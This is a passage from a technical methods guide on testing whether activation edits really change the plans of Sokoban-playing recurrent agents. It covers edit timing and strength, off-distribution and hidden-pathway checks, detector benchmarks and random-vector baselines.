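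The results may well vary by level. For example, the network might adopt the new plan on open boards but not on narrow ones, so the experimenter should look at the readings for each level as well as the averages.

Running each level again without the edit, while the agent waits for the same 14 steps, shows how often it changes its route anyway. This matters because the unedited agent switched paths in the level with two equal paths. The experimenter should also run a mirrored version of each level, since a bias such as the Taufeeque network's preference for "down" over "right" can decide between routes of equal length.

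In the other run, the experimenter doesn't edit the state but blocks the short route with a wall, so the agent forms the longer plan itself. Removing the wall then puts the agent in the same position as after an edit, with a longer plan on a board that has a shorter route. If edited plans disappear as often as naturally formed ones, the network treats them alike. If they disappear far more often, the edit probably failed to produce a complete plan. The experimenter should check that the plans were equally complete before release, because an unfinished plan is easier to replace whatever its origin.

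Fading alone doesn't prove rejection either. Bush and colleagues also tested their network on boards with no agent. It still planned routes for the boxes, but on some boards the plan disappeared after many steps, even though the board hadn't changed. They have no explanation for this. These boards are very unlike the training levels, so plans may not fade this way on ordinary levels, but if they did, the unedited run would show it.

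### When in the episode to edit

An edit at the start of an episode can influence the plan easily because the network has not yet settled on one. In the example of two equally good box routes, both were visible by the second tick, and the network had settled on one by the sixth, at the end of the second step. An edit during those ticks only has to give one route an advantage, while a later edit has to displace a route that is already suppressing the alternatives.

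In an extreme case of early editing, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) made the network choose the longer of two routes. They wrote both unfinished routes into the starting state and made no further edits. This was enough to establish the longer route, but they had written 11 of its 13 squares, and the edits did not have to displace a settled plan. When they left one more of its squares blank, the network chose the shorter route, although a route grows by about one square in a single update.

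The wall examples from the Bush network also suggest that plans become harder to change. The agent switched to the new route in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, but not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Five selected examples on different boards cannot establish a trend, but an experimenter could test for one by removing the same wall at different steps.

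Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained their probes without the first five steps of each episode, because the plan was still forming, but they made the edits in both custom levels during the first four steps. The vectors therefore came from later states and may not match the way the network represents a plan at the start. This could have made the edits less effective and the agent more likely to return to another route.

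Before editing at the start, an experimenter should measure how well the probe works on early states. A low F1 can mean that the probe fits those states poorly or that the early plan differs from what the agent later does. Training a second probe on the first five steps would help distinguish the two. If it does much better than the original on new early states, the original vector was a poor fit for them.

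The agent tends to pace in circles, and most of these cycles begin within the first five steps. If it leaves the edited path soon after release, it may therefore be about to return. Classifying its route by the next box push avoids counting such a detour as a change of plan. For edits to the agent's path alone, the experimenter can remove any complete circles before comparing routes.

The effect of an edit probably depends on when it is made, so a study should test edits at several fixed times, such as before the first step, after five steps and after the first box reaches its target, and report the results for each time separately. Averaging over all steps would hide the difference between establishing a plan and replacing one.

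### What changes in a feed-forward network

A feed-forward network has no recurrent state, so it computes its plan anew at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a feed-forward residual network (ResNet) with nine blocks of convolutional layers to play Sokoban. A probe that read activations from all its layers predicted the directions of box pushes with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC(3,3), although the test levels differed. The ResNet's plan improved from layer to layer, with most of the gain in the first four layers, rather than from step to step as the DRC's does.

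An edit to such a network, however strong, affects only the later layers in the same step. Repeating the edit at every step can't make the network carry the edited plan forward, so a high success rate with repeated edits can never be evidence that the network has adopted the plan.

A ResNet may still appear to keep an edited plan, because one changed move can put the agent or a box where the new route is the best way to continue. An experimenter could steer both the ResNet and the DRC through the same first move, stop editing and count how often each completes the new route. The ResNet's rate would show how much of the DRC's apparent persistence can come from the changed board alone. The ResNet solves 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels and the DRC(3,3) solves 76.6%, so the comparison should use only levels that both agents can solve from the position after the first move.

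## Checking that the edited state is one the network could reach

Training shapes how a network responds to the states it passes through during play. Its responses to other states are by-products of that training and may involve computations that normal play doesn't use. If an edit moves the recurrent state far from its usual values and the agent then pushes a box to the right, the push may come from one of those computations instead of from the plan. Researchers call such a state off-distribution, a term that also covers a normal state combined with an observation that never accompanies it.

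### How an edit can succeed for the wrong reason

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use the term hidden pathway for any part of a network that is inactive in normal operation but influences the output after an edit. Their simplest example has four activations that feed three units. The network chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states:

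- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The units then respond as follows:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state, unedited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
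| B (0, 0, 1, 0), edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (0, 0, 1, 1), edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds in both cases, but for (0, 0, 1, 0) the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count two successes, but would learn nothing from (0, 0, 1, 0) about how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues call this pernicious divergence.

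Other departures have no immediate effect on the policy. Adding a change v to h does not alter the output of a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. In the Taufeeque network, the policy network maps 3,200 values of h (32 channels on 100 squares) to 256 hidden units, so at least 2,944 independent directions of change have no effect on those units. In a recurrent agent, though, the same h also feeds the gates at the next tick, so a change that does not affect the policy now may still affect a later move.

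An edit that looks harmless on one board can also cause problems on another. In an extended version of the example, the edited network switches from A to a third class once a value supplied by the context passes 0.75. In the unedited network, this value had to pass 1 before it could produce the third class. A Sokoban agent's context changes whenever a box moves, so an edit that doesn't change the next few moves could still change one much later. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting how far each edit moves the state.

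They also stress that the harm from an off-distribution edit depends on the claim the edit is meant to support. Such an edit can still show that certain activations influence the agent's moves, and someone who only wants to steer the agent may not care how the edit works. But the edit is much weaker evidence that those activations work like a plan in normal play.

### Sweeping the edit strength

A stronger edit is more likely to displace the old plan, but also more likely to push the state off-distribution. Bush and colleagues varied the edit strength α on their shortcut levels and found that the success rate was highest at intermediate values. The total size of the edit seems to matter too, since editing extra squares helped only when α was low. Adding vectors of equal length at three squares gives a change √3 times as long as adding one, so a three-square edit at α = 1 is as long as a one-square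 edit at α ≈ 1.7.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) searched a grid of strengths for each probe and chose target readings of 30 for box direction and 10 for agent direction. Success rates are low both when an edit is too weak to change the move and when it is so strong that the agent acts at random. A sweep should therefore report the rates of intended, original and other moves separately at each α. The rate of other moves should rise when the edit starts to disrupt the network.

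A target reading of 30 may be far above normal. If the probe converts readings into probabilities in the usual way, a reading of 30 for one direction and 0 for the other four classes implies odds of e³⁰/4 to 1, or almost three trillion to one. A reading of 10 implies odds of about 5,500 to one. A probe can be overconfident, so these odds do not prove that the readings are unnatural. Recording the probe's readings at squares where the unedited agent goes on to push a box in that direction would test this directly, and their median would be a sensible first choice for α.

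#### Choosing α on the cases used for the score

In their main text, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a validation split for choosing the probes' learning rate and L1 penalty, but no separate set of cases for choosing α. If they chose α using the same cases they scored, the reported success rates are somewhat too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

In the simplest case, where ten strengths are equally good and their measured success rates have independent errors with standard error s, this bias makes the highest measured rate exceed the true rate by about 1.5s on average. The box probe's average score of 49.3% has a margin of 2.0 points, which implies that s is about 1, so the bias would be about 1.5 points. That is far too small to explain the gap between the box probe and the agent probe.

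The same practice could matter much more on a small set of levels. At a success rate of 80%, s is 2.8 points for 200 independent levels and 8 points for 25, so choosing the best of ten strengths could add about 4 points with 200 levels and 12 with 25. The real bias would be smaller because every strength is tested on the same levels, so the errors partly cancel. This problem doesn't affect the main results of Bush and colleagues, who add the probe's vector without a multiplier.

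Selection by success rate has a more serious drawback, which a larger sample does not remove. A strength that triggers the wanted move through a hidden pathway scores as well as one that changes the plan. The experimenter should therefore choose the strength α on pilot levels, as with the layer, and consider only strengths that keep the state within normal limits. If several strengths do equally well, the lowest is the safest. All mirrored copies of a level should go into the same set, or the pilot levels will not be separate from the test levels.

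### Range

The easiest check is whether each edited value is possible. In the Taufeeque network, h = o · tanh(c), and both factors have absolute values below 1, so h lies strictly between −1 and 1 for any input. The same limit applies to an ordinary LSTM, in which o lies between 0 and 1.

The cell state c has no fixed limit, but it can grow only gradually. Each tick keeps at most all of the old c and adds i · j, whose absolute value is below 1. If c starts the episode at zero, its absolute value must stay below the number of ticks so far, so below 3 at the end of the first step. With a constant forget gate f, it cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). Edits that repeatedly add to c can push it past these limits, even when each addition is small.

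Within a tick, c also limits h, which can't be larger in magnitude than tanh(c). Suppose c is 0.2 and an experimenter raises h from 0.16 to 0.8. Values of 0.2 for c and 0.8 for h may each be common in that channel, but tanh(0.2) is only 0.197, so the network could never have produced them together. Raising c to at least 1.1 as well would make the pair possible. This is a reason to edit c and h together and choose values that satisfy the limit.

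Values inside these mathematical limits may still be far from anything the network produces in play. For each layer, tick and channel, the experimenter can record the range that covers 99.8% of unedited values and count how many edited values fall outside it. This count needs to be compared with the count for unedited squares, because with 32 independent channels, about 6% of those would have at least one value outside its range.

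### Distance

Values that are all in range can still form an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector a lies from the average μ of a reference set, relative to how the activations normally vary and vary together:

    D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference set. With one channel, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. With more channels, normal distances grow, because every channel contributes some deviation. If d channels follow a Gaussian distribution, D² has a chi-squared distribution with mean d, which gives these values:

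| Number of values | Typical distance | 95% of normal states lie below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 32 (c or h of one layer at one square) | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 192 (c and h of all three layers at one square) | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

A cut-off of 2 is therefore reasonable for one channel but useless for 32, where only about one normal state in two billion would lie below it. The same problem can arise in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score answers when a language model is trained on human preferences. By default, the library flags any edited activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2, although one of the two models in the paper has 4,096 values per position. If the activations are anywhere near Gaussian, it will flag almost everything.

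The library then labels a flagged edit pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original score difference, and harmless if it is smaller. When nearly every edit is flagged, the label depends only on the size of the effect. A similar rule for Sokoban would label every edit that changed the agent's move pernicious, including those that worked as intended.

Real activations are not Gaussian, so it is better to take the cut-off from data. The experimenter can fit μ and Σ to activations from unedited runs on one set of levels, calculate D for unedited runs on another set, and use the 95th percentile of D as the cut-off. The reference states should come from the same layer, the same tick and the same kind of square. For an edit that writes "push right" at a box, the best reference states come from the squares of other boxes that the unedited agent later pushes right. Comparing the edited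 state with states from all squares would be misleading, because most squares are empty floor where no push is planned.

Even a well-chosen cut-off can miss a large edit. Suppose an edit moves the state by three standard deviations along one direction and leaves the other 31 unchanged. On average, D² rises from 32 to 41, so D is about 6.4, still below the cut-off of 6.8. The ordinary variation in the other directions hides the change. The experimenter should therefore also compare the probe's reading with its normal values, because the probe measures the direction the edit was designed to change.

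### Consistency between squares and with the board

An edit can pass both checks at every square and still produce a state that is implausible as a whole. Suppose one channel has a correlation of 0.95 between two neighbouring squares. If both squares are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their joint distance is 1.5, which is normal. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, neither value is unusual by itself, but the joint distance is 9.5.

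Grant and colleagues prove that mixing parts of different states almost always carries this risk. They assume that natural states form a convex region. Copying some values from one natural state into another is then certain to give a state inside the region only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so that the possible range of each value does not depend on the others. This is very unlikely in a network whose channels work together to represent routes. Even though each value copied from a donor state is realistic, the network may therefore be unable to reach the combined state.

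In Sokoban, the rules of the game provide some consistency checks that other networks lack. An experimenter can read the edited plan with a probe and count how often:

- a route leads into a wall or stops before it reaches a target;
- two boxes have routes to the same target;
- a planned push requires the agent to stand inside a wall;
- a square contains a planned push but no box will ever reach it.

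Unedited plans break these rules too, especially in the first few steps, so edited plans should be compared with unedited plans at the same point in the episode. The probe should come from a different training run than the edit vector. This check may still miss contradictions in information that probes do not read.

A more general check is to train a small model on unedited play to predict the state at one square from the observation and the states at the eight surrounding squares. If the model's error at an edited square is far above its usual error, the edited state does not fit its surroundings. Including the observation lets the check also detect conflicts between the edited state and the unedited board.

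Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that their single-square edits failed because other squares held contradictory information. The same measurements could test this. If they were right, the failures should occur mainly in the most contradictory states, and would be little evidence about whether the agent uses its plan.

### Whether the state returns to normal

A distance measured immediately after the edit describes what the experimenter did, so it should be measured again over the following ticks to show how the network responded. These later measurements should cover all three layers and include unedited squares, since a disturbance can spread.

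| Distance after several ticks | Edited plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Still present | The network now produces a normal state that contains the new plan |
| Normal | Gone | The network has repaired the edit |
| High | Still present | The new behaviour may depend on the abnormal state |
| Rising | Unstable or unreadable | The edit has disrupted the network |

An edit that is off-distribution for a single tick is less worrying if the state soon becomes normal and the new plan survives. But a short disturbance can have lasting effects, such as changing the plan for another box, so a state that later looks normal does not prove that the network reached the new plan by a normal process.

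If the edit is repeated, the most useful time to measure the state is just before each new edit, when the network has had the longest time to respond. If the edit is applied every tick, the network gets only one update between edits, and its state may have no chance to return to normal until the editing stops. The reference states also need to come from the same point in the episode, because activations change as boxes reach their targets.

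### The dispute over dormant pathways

The worry that an edit can succeed unnaturally predates the work of Grant and colleagues. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that an experimenter can change a network's output by copying activations along a direction that the network does not normally use. Such a direction combines a part that varies from input to input but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but normally stays constant. Copying along it moves the second part, called a dormant pathway, and the output changes as if the experimenter had found the right variable. In a reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

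An example from Grant and colleagues shows how convincing a false success can be. It uses a related construction, in which two values normally cancel each other. Suppose a decision depends on the sign of

    y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural states, so only h₃ and h₄ matter. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision has switched to that of the donor, and the copied value is normal, yet h₂ has no net effect on any natural decision. A range check would pass this edit. A joint check would catch it at once, because h₁ and h₂ now differ. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

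### Testing the detectors against known answers

It is hard to tell whether a check detects edits that worked for the wrong reason, because in an ordinary network nobody knows which edits those are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway is inactive unless its input exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces, so the models answer those prompts as before. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which edits depended on them.

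They made about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she". Some edits produced the intended answer through the wrong mechanism, meaning that the answer flipped when the pathways were off. They measured how well each detector separated these edits from the others that produced the intended answer. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance. "Visible" pathways drive at least one unit outside its normal range. "In-range" pathways keep every unit within its range, so only the combination is abnormal.

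| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of the off-distribution part on other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later units to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also projecting later activity onto nearby natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

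Distance from natural states, measured at the edited site, was a poor way to detect successes that came from the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, these were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Their design may exaggerate this difference, because they made the hidden pathways strong enough for a small overshoot to have a large effect.

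A large distance does not prove that an edit is harmful either. In a small artificial network, distance cut-offs low enough to catch 90% of the harmful edits also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Range and distance checks are therefore useful in a Sokoban experiment for finding gross errors, such as a wrong sign or an edit that has built up too far, but passing them does not show that an edit worked through the plan.

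Limiting later activity worked better because it tests what the decision depends on. Liu and Chen rerun the edited model while keeping every later unit within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer largely disappears, the edit relied on abnormal activity. For visible pathways, this method partly resembles switching off the planted units, so its high scores there are an upper bound. No method reliably detected the in-range pathways, which are the harder test.

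The results also show that searching for a successful edit can lead to hidden pathways. When the researchers trained an edit direction to change the pronoun in models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. Strength mattered even without such training. When they applied a direction trained on the original model at 0.2 to 4 times its normal strength, 31% to 77% of its pronoun successes depended mainly on the visible pathways. On the verb task, the share was only 2% to 24%.

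In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on units outside their normal range. This gives some support to Wu and colleagues, but the test for out-of-range units detected at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathway stayed within the normal range. It could therefore have missed almost all successes of that kind.

### What carries over to the Sokoban agents

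None of these detectors has been tried on a DRC agent. The algebra of null spaces and mixed states applies to any network, and in any network a successful edit can work for the wrong reason. But the measured error rates come from language models and small artificial networks, and may be quite different for an agent that updates its state several times per move.

Some differences favour the Sokoban experiments. The probe vectors were trained to predict future moves in natural play, not to change behaviour, so no optimiser was searching for hidden pathways. The experimenters did choose among edit strengths, but that is a far smaller search. At least after the next update, the limit on h also rules out extreme values that a language model's activations can reach.

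Recurrence gives the network more chances to repair an abnormal state, but also more chances to spread it. The gates in the Taufeeque network vary smoothly and are almost never completely off, so a silent unit like the one in the example is more likely to occur in the policy network than in the recurrent layers.

Researchers could adapt the test of Liu and Chen to these agents as follows:

1. Run the unedited agent on many levels and record the normal range of every recurrent channel and every hidden unit of the policy network, separately for each tick and each move the agent chose.
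2. Edit the state on new levels, and record the route.
3. Repeat the run with the same edit, but limit every value that the network computes afterwards to the normal range for the move chosen in the edited run.
4. Apply the same limits to unedited runs, to check that they do not disrupt normal play.

If the agent still follows the edited route, the result did not require abnormal values in single units. If it returns to the old route, the result probably did require them, although the network may compensate for the limits in later ticks, which would make this harder to judge. In either case, the edited state could still be an abnormal combination of normal values.

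The researchers could find out what the test can detect by giving the policy network an extra hidden unit that stays inactive in all recorded play but makes one move more likely when a strong edit activates it. If the test fails to find this unit, it would also miss a similar one that arose in training.

Edits can also be trained to produce less abnormal states. Grant and colleagues trained one to bring the state close to the average of natural states with the desired properties. In a small artificial network, the edited states would then have to move an average of 0.007, down from 0.032, to match natural ones, and accuracy did not fall. Edits whose states were closer to natural ones also tended to work better on classes they weren't trained on.

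Liu and Chen used a similar penalty in GPT-2, but applied it to activity after the edit. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred the edit from the directions that normally carry the answer, the penalty helped little, and over 90% of the remaining successes still depended on the pathways. For a Sokoban agent, the corresponding penalty would keep the states at later ticks close to those in which the unedited agent plans the same route. It could help only if the experimenter had chosen a part of the state that carries the plan.

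## Comparison edits that rule out other causes

When an agent takes the long route after an edit, a new plan is only one possible reason. At least four other explanations are possible, and each needs its own comparison edit:

- **General disruption.** Any disturbance of that size might throw the agent off its usual route. The comparison is an equally large edit without plan content.
- **Suppression of the old route.** The edit may only have made the short route unusable, after which the agent found the long one in its ordinary way. Here the experimenter has to test the blocking and the writing separately.
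- **A push on the next action.** The edit may have changed one move, after which the long route was the best way to continue. The comparison is to force that move without editing any activations.
- **A sensitive square.** Any edit at a box's square might change what the agent does with that box. To test this, the experimenter writes a different direction at the same square.

### The random-probe baseline

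To check for general disruption, Bush and colleagues repeated their shortcut experiments with five randomly initialised probes, scaling their vectors to a length similar to the trained ones. The success rates below are in percent, and the last two columns are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Levels and edited layer | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error | Best random probe reached at least |
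|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, 1 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 14.6 | 59 |
| Agent-Shortcut, 2 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 16.5 | 66 |
| Agent-Shortcut, 3 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 16.9 | 69 |
| Box-Shortcut, 1 | 31.5 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 36 |
| Box-Shortcut, 2 | 30.9 | 25.8 | 11.5 | 48 |
| Box-Shortcut, 3 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 10 |

The last column follows from simple algebra. If the five rates have average m and standard deviation s, and the highest rate is M, the sum of their squares can't exceed M times their sum. Rearranging gives

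    M ≥ m + 0.8 · s² / m

For agent paths in layer 3, M is at least 69%, so at least one random probe sent the agent down the long path on more than two thirds of the levels. Other probes must have done so rarely. For example, rates of 90, 38, 10, 1 and 0% would give almost exactly the published average and standard deviation.

The trained vectors did better than the random average in every layer, but layer 3 gives much stronger evidence than layer 1 that the content of the vector matters. In layer 3, the gap for box routes is 76.5 points, and no random probe can have succeeded on more than about 15% of levels. In layer 1, the trained vectors succeeded on 56.2% of levels for box routes and the random ones on 31.5%, a gap of only 24.7 points. More than half of the layer 1 successes might therefore have occurred without any plan content in the vector.

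The large differences between random probes may come from their NEVER vectors. The researchers added a probe's single NEVER vector to every short-route square on every level, whereas the directional vector depended on which way the long route began. A random probe that worked on most levels therefore probably did so because of its NEVER vector.

A random vector might work because it resembles the trained NEVER vector. Two random directions in 32 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.18 in absolute value, and about one random vector in twenty has a cosine of at least 0.3 with the trained NEVER vector. Adding such a vector raises the NEVER reading at least 30% as much as the trained edit does. An experimenter could check whether the random vectors with the highest cosines were the ones that succeeded. If so, that would support the claim that the NEVER direction matters. If vectors with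 no overlap succeeded just as often, general disruption would be the better explanation.

### How many random vectors are enough

Testing each random probe on 200 levels measures that probe's success rate quite well, but gives little information about other random probes. For agent paths in layer 3, the standard error of the average is 37.9/√5, or about 17 points. A 95% interval that allows for having only five values extends about 47 points either side of the average, covering zero to roughly 75%. The trained vectors' success rate is above that range, so they are clearly better than the average random vector, but these data don't establish whether the baseline is nearer 10% or 60%.

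The number of random vectors needed for a 95% margin of m points is about

    n = (1.96 · s / m)²

With s = 37.9, a margin of 10 points requires 56 vectors and a margin of 5 points requires 221. An estimate of s from five values is unreliable, but success rates lie between 0 and 100%, so their true standard deviation can't exceed 50 points. About 97 vectors are therefore enough for a 10-point margin whatever the true standard deviation is.

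Testing more vectors needn't take much more computation. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between vectors, so it is better to test more vectors on fewer levels each. Testing five vectors on 200 levels takes 1,000 runs. The same number of runs would cover 40 vectors on 25 levels each, using one randomly chosen version of each level design, and would cut the standard error from 17 points to about 6.

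Five random vectors are too few to show, at the 5% level, that the trained vector is better than random ones. If it were no better than a typical random vector, it would still beat all five one time in six. It would have to beat all of at least 19 random vectors for that chance to fall to 5%. The five trained probes do not add much evidence, because logistic regression has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so five training runs on the same data should end at nearly the same vector.

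### What equal length leaves unmatched

Two vectors of the same length can differ in at least three ways that affect the agent's behaviour.

The activations may vary much more along one vector than along the other. Suppose the trained vector has length 1 and points in a direction in which activations have a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding it moves the state by two standard deviations. A random vector of the same length might be split equally between that direction and one with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Adding this vector moves the state by about 14 standard deviations, seven times as many. If such a large change stops the agent from solving the level, the baseline falls. A low baseline can therefore mean that the random edits were too disruptive to be a fair comparison.

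The two vectors also change the probe's readings by different amounts. This is intended, since the comparison vector should have no plan content. But a random vector changes every reading a little by chance, and it may raise the reading for NEVER or one of the directions enough to affect the plan.

Finally, repeated additions build up more in channels with higher forget gates, so two vectors that start at the same length can differ more than threefold in length after several steps. To check this, the experimenter can hold the agent still, apply each edit for ten steps and measure how far the state has moved from an unedited run. If the agent could move, the two runs would soon have different boards, which would also change the state.

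### Random directions from the network's own activations

A better comparison vector varies in the way that the network's activations normally do. If Σ is the covariance matrix of unedited activations at the relevant kind of square, an experimenter can find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, draw a vector z of independent standard normal numbers and calculate

    r = Lz

The result lies mostly in directions in which the network's state often changes. A simpler method with a similar effect is to subtract the activations at one randomly chosen square from those at another in unedited play.

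Such a vector can contain a good deal of plan content, because planned moves are part of what makes activations vary. To remove the part that the probes can read, let W contain the class vectors of both probes, one in each row. The corrected vector is

    r' = r − ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁺Wr

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. Adding r' leaves all ten readings unchanged, and r' still varies like natural activations in the remaining directions.

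Multiplying r' by a constant can match either the trained vector's ordinary length or its length in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance it moves the state), but usually not both. The experimenter can draw thousands of vectors, scale each to the trained vector's ordinary length, and keep those whose length in standard deviations is within 10% of the trained vector's. If too few remain, the experimenter can instead run two comparisons, one matched on each measure.

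These vectors can still change information about box positions, or parts of the plan that the probes miss. If they often send the agent down the long route, the experimenter should examine what they changed before attributing their success to disruption. If they rarely do so while the trained vector usually does, general disruption is a poor explanation for the trained vector's effect.

### True plan vectors at the wrong squares

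Even a well-matched random vector differs from the trained one in many unknown ways. Adding the trained vector at other squares avoids this problem. If a "push right" vector changes the route when added at the box but not at a distant floor square, its effect depends on location, as the effect of a plan entry should. If it works equally well anywhere, it probably acts through something global, such as the board-wide averages that each layer receives.

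Most floor squares already have the reading NEVER, so adding a NEVER vector there changes little and almost guarantees a negative result. It is better to edit squares that the agent plans to cross later for another purpose, on a detour it could easily avoid. The edit should then change that later path but not the choice between the short and long routes.

The new squares also have to be far enough away. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), many channels are shifted by a square and each layer passes plan entries to neighbouring squares, so an edit one square from the box may still reach the box's plan. Squares at least three away from both routes are safer, although a repeated edit can eventually spread that far.

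For box edits, the most informative wrong square is one that holds another box. Writing "push right" there should make the agent push that box right, if the level allows it, and leave the first box on its short route. An edit that disturbed the agent in general would produce neither result reliably.

### The wrong direction at the right square

Suppose the short route begins with pushing a box down and the long route begins with pushing it right. An experimenter can write each of the four directions at the box's square, one at a time:

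- "Right" should lead to the long route.
- "Down" agrees with the existing plan, so the agent should keep the short route. If it switches anyway, the edit is disrupting it.
- "Up" and "left" should lead to pushes up and left. If the agent pushes the box right instead, any edit that weakens "down" is enough, and the content of "right" adds nothing.

This comparison is particularly useful for additive edits. In networks where directions compete, such as the Taufeeque network, a strong entry for any new direction weakens the old one. If the box has only one other useful route, the agent may then take it regardless of which new direction the experimenter wrote.

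The level has to allow all four pushes, so the box needs a free square on every side and the agent has to be able to reach each one. Otherwise a wall could explain why the box did not move up. The extra pushes should also leave the level solvable, so the agent has no good reason to reject them.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) came close to this comparison when they tried all three alternative directions for a box. Their average score can show that an edit's effect depends on the direction written. If the effect didn't depend on direction, the agent would have the same probability of making a given move after each of the three edits. A move can match at most one of the three written directions, so the average score couldn't exceed 33.3%.

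The box-direction probe's average of 49.3% is well above this limit. If the researchers tried all three directions at every step, disruption that doesn't depend on the written direction can't explain the result. This argument doesn't apply to the agent-direction probe, whose average is below the limit, or to best-case scores, which need only one match in three tries. It also doesn't rule out that the edit directly influences the next action or that the box's square has a special role.

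The researchers' other probes also provide a partial comparison. Edits with the next-box and next-target probes used target readings of 40 and 30, at least as high as the 30 used for box direction, but had the intended effect only about 5% of the time. A strong edit along a trained vector is evidently not enough to produce the intended effect. But the same target reading can require changes of very different sizes. Each probe also had its own intended effect, so the 5% figure does not show how often the edits changed the move in some other way.

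### Blocking the old route and writing a new one

The main success rates for the shortcut edits do not show whether the NEVER part or the directional part caused the success. If the combined edit succeeds on 95% of levels, for example, the NEVER part alone might succeed on 90% and the directional part alone on 10%, or the reverse.

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues tested the two parts of the edit separately. In the NEVER-only condition, they wrote no direction on the long route. In the direction-only condition, they left the short route unedited. Removing the NEVER part lowered success far more for agent paths than for box routes. They report the rates for both conditions only in plots and do not discuss the NEVER-only condition separately in the text.

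The direction-only result makes the box edits better evidence of a written plan than the agent edits, even though the combined edit succeeded more often for agent paths. The direction-only box edit adds a directional entry at the box but leaves the short route intact. If the agent takes the new route anyway, it has responded to what the experimenter wrote about that route.

Blocking is weaker evidence because a shortcut level has only two good routes. If an edit stops a competent agent from using the short route, the agent will take the long one, whether the edit changed its plan, damaged the activations for those squares or falsely signalled an obstacle there. The agent finds the long route itself, using the unedited board. A successful NEVER-only edit therefore shows that the edited activations affect whether the agent uses those squares, but not that they represent a route.

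A NEVER edit may work by making the network treat the edited square as a wall. The agent never steps onto a wall, so every wall square is labeled NEVER in the probe's training data, and the probe may have learned to detect walls as well as floor that the agent plans to avoid. If the Bush network removes blocked routes as the Taufeeque network does, a NEVER edit could trigger the same process. Training a second probe only on floor squares would give a NEVER vector that doesn't distinguish walls from floor. Comparing edits made with the two vectors would show how much of the effect depends on resembling a wall.

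Levels with three routes would separate the effects of blocking and writing more clearly. Suppose a level has one short route and two longer ones of equal length that start in different directions. Blocking the short route leaves the agent to choose between the other two by its own preference. If the agent then takes whichever long route has its start written in, blocking can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

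### Forcing the first move

If the agent in an Agent-Shortcut level starts next to the long path, the directional part of the edit describes its next move. The edit could work by making that move more likely, without changing the agent's plan for later moves.

To test whether the changed first move is enough to explain the new route, an experimenter can leave the activations unedited and replace the agent's chosen action with the first move of the long path. If this agent usually turns back, while an agent that made the same move because of an edit usually continues, the move is not enough to explain the new route. Both agents should run without edits after that move, particularly without NEVER vectors on the short route, which would keep an agent from turning back.

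Box-Shortcut levels are less open to this explanation if the agent has to walk before its first push, because the direction written at the box then often differs from the agent's next move. An experimenter could select levels in which the two always differ.

### Using the same schedule for every edit

A comparison edit should match the main edit in everything except the feature it tests, including the layer, the point within the tick, the strength, the number of squares, the number of repetitions and the stopping rule. The stopping rule is easy to overlook because the same written rule can produce very different schedules.

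In the shortcut experiments, a vector that failed to produce the planned move was applied more times than one that succeeded, because the directional part of the edit stopped only after the agent made that move. If the agent never made the move and never solved the level, both parts continued for at least 115 steps.

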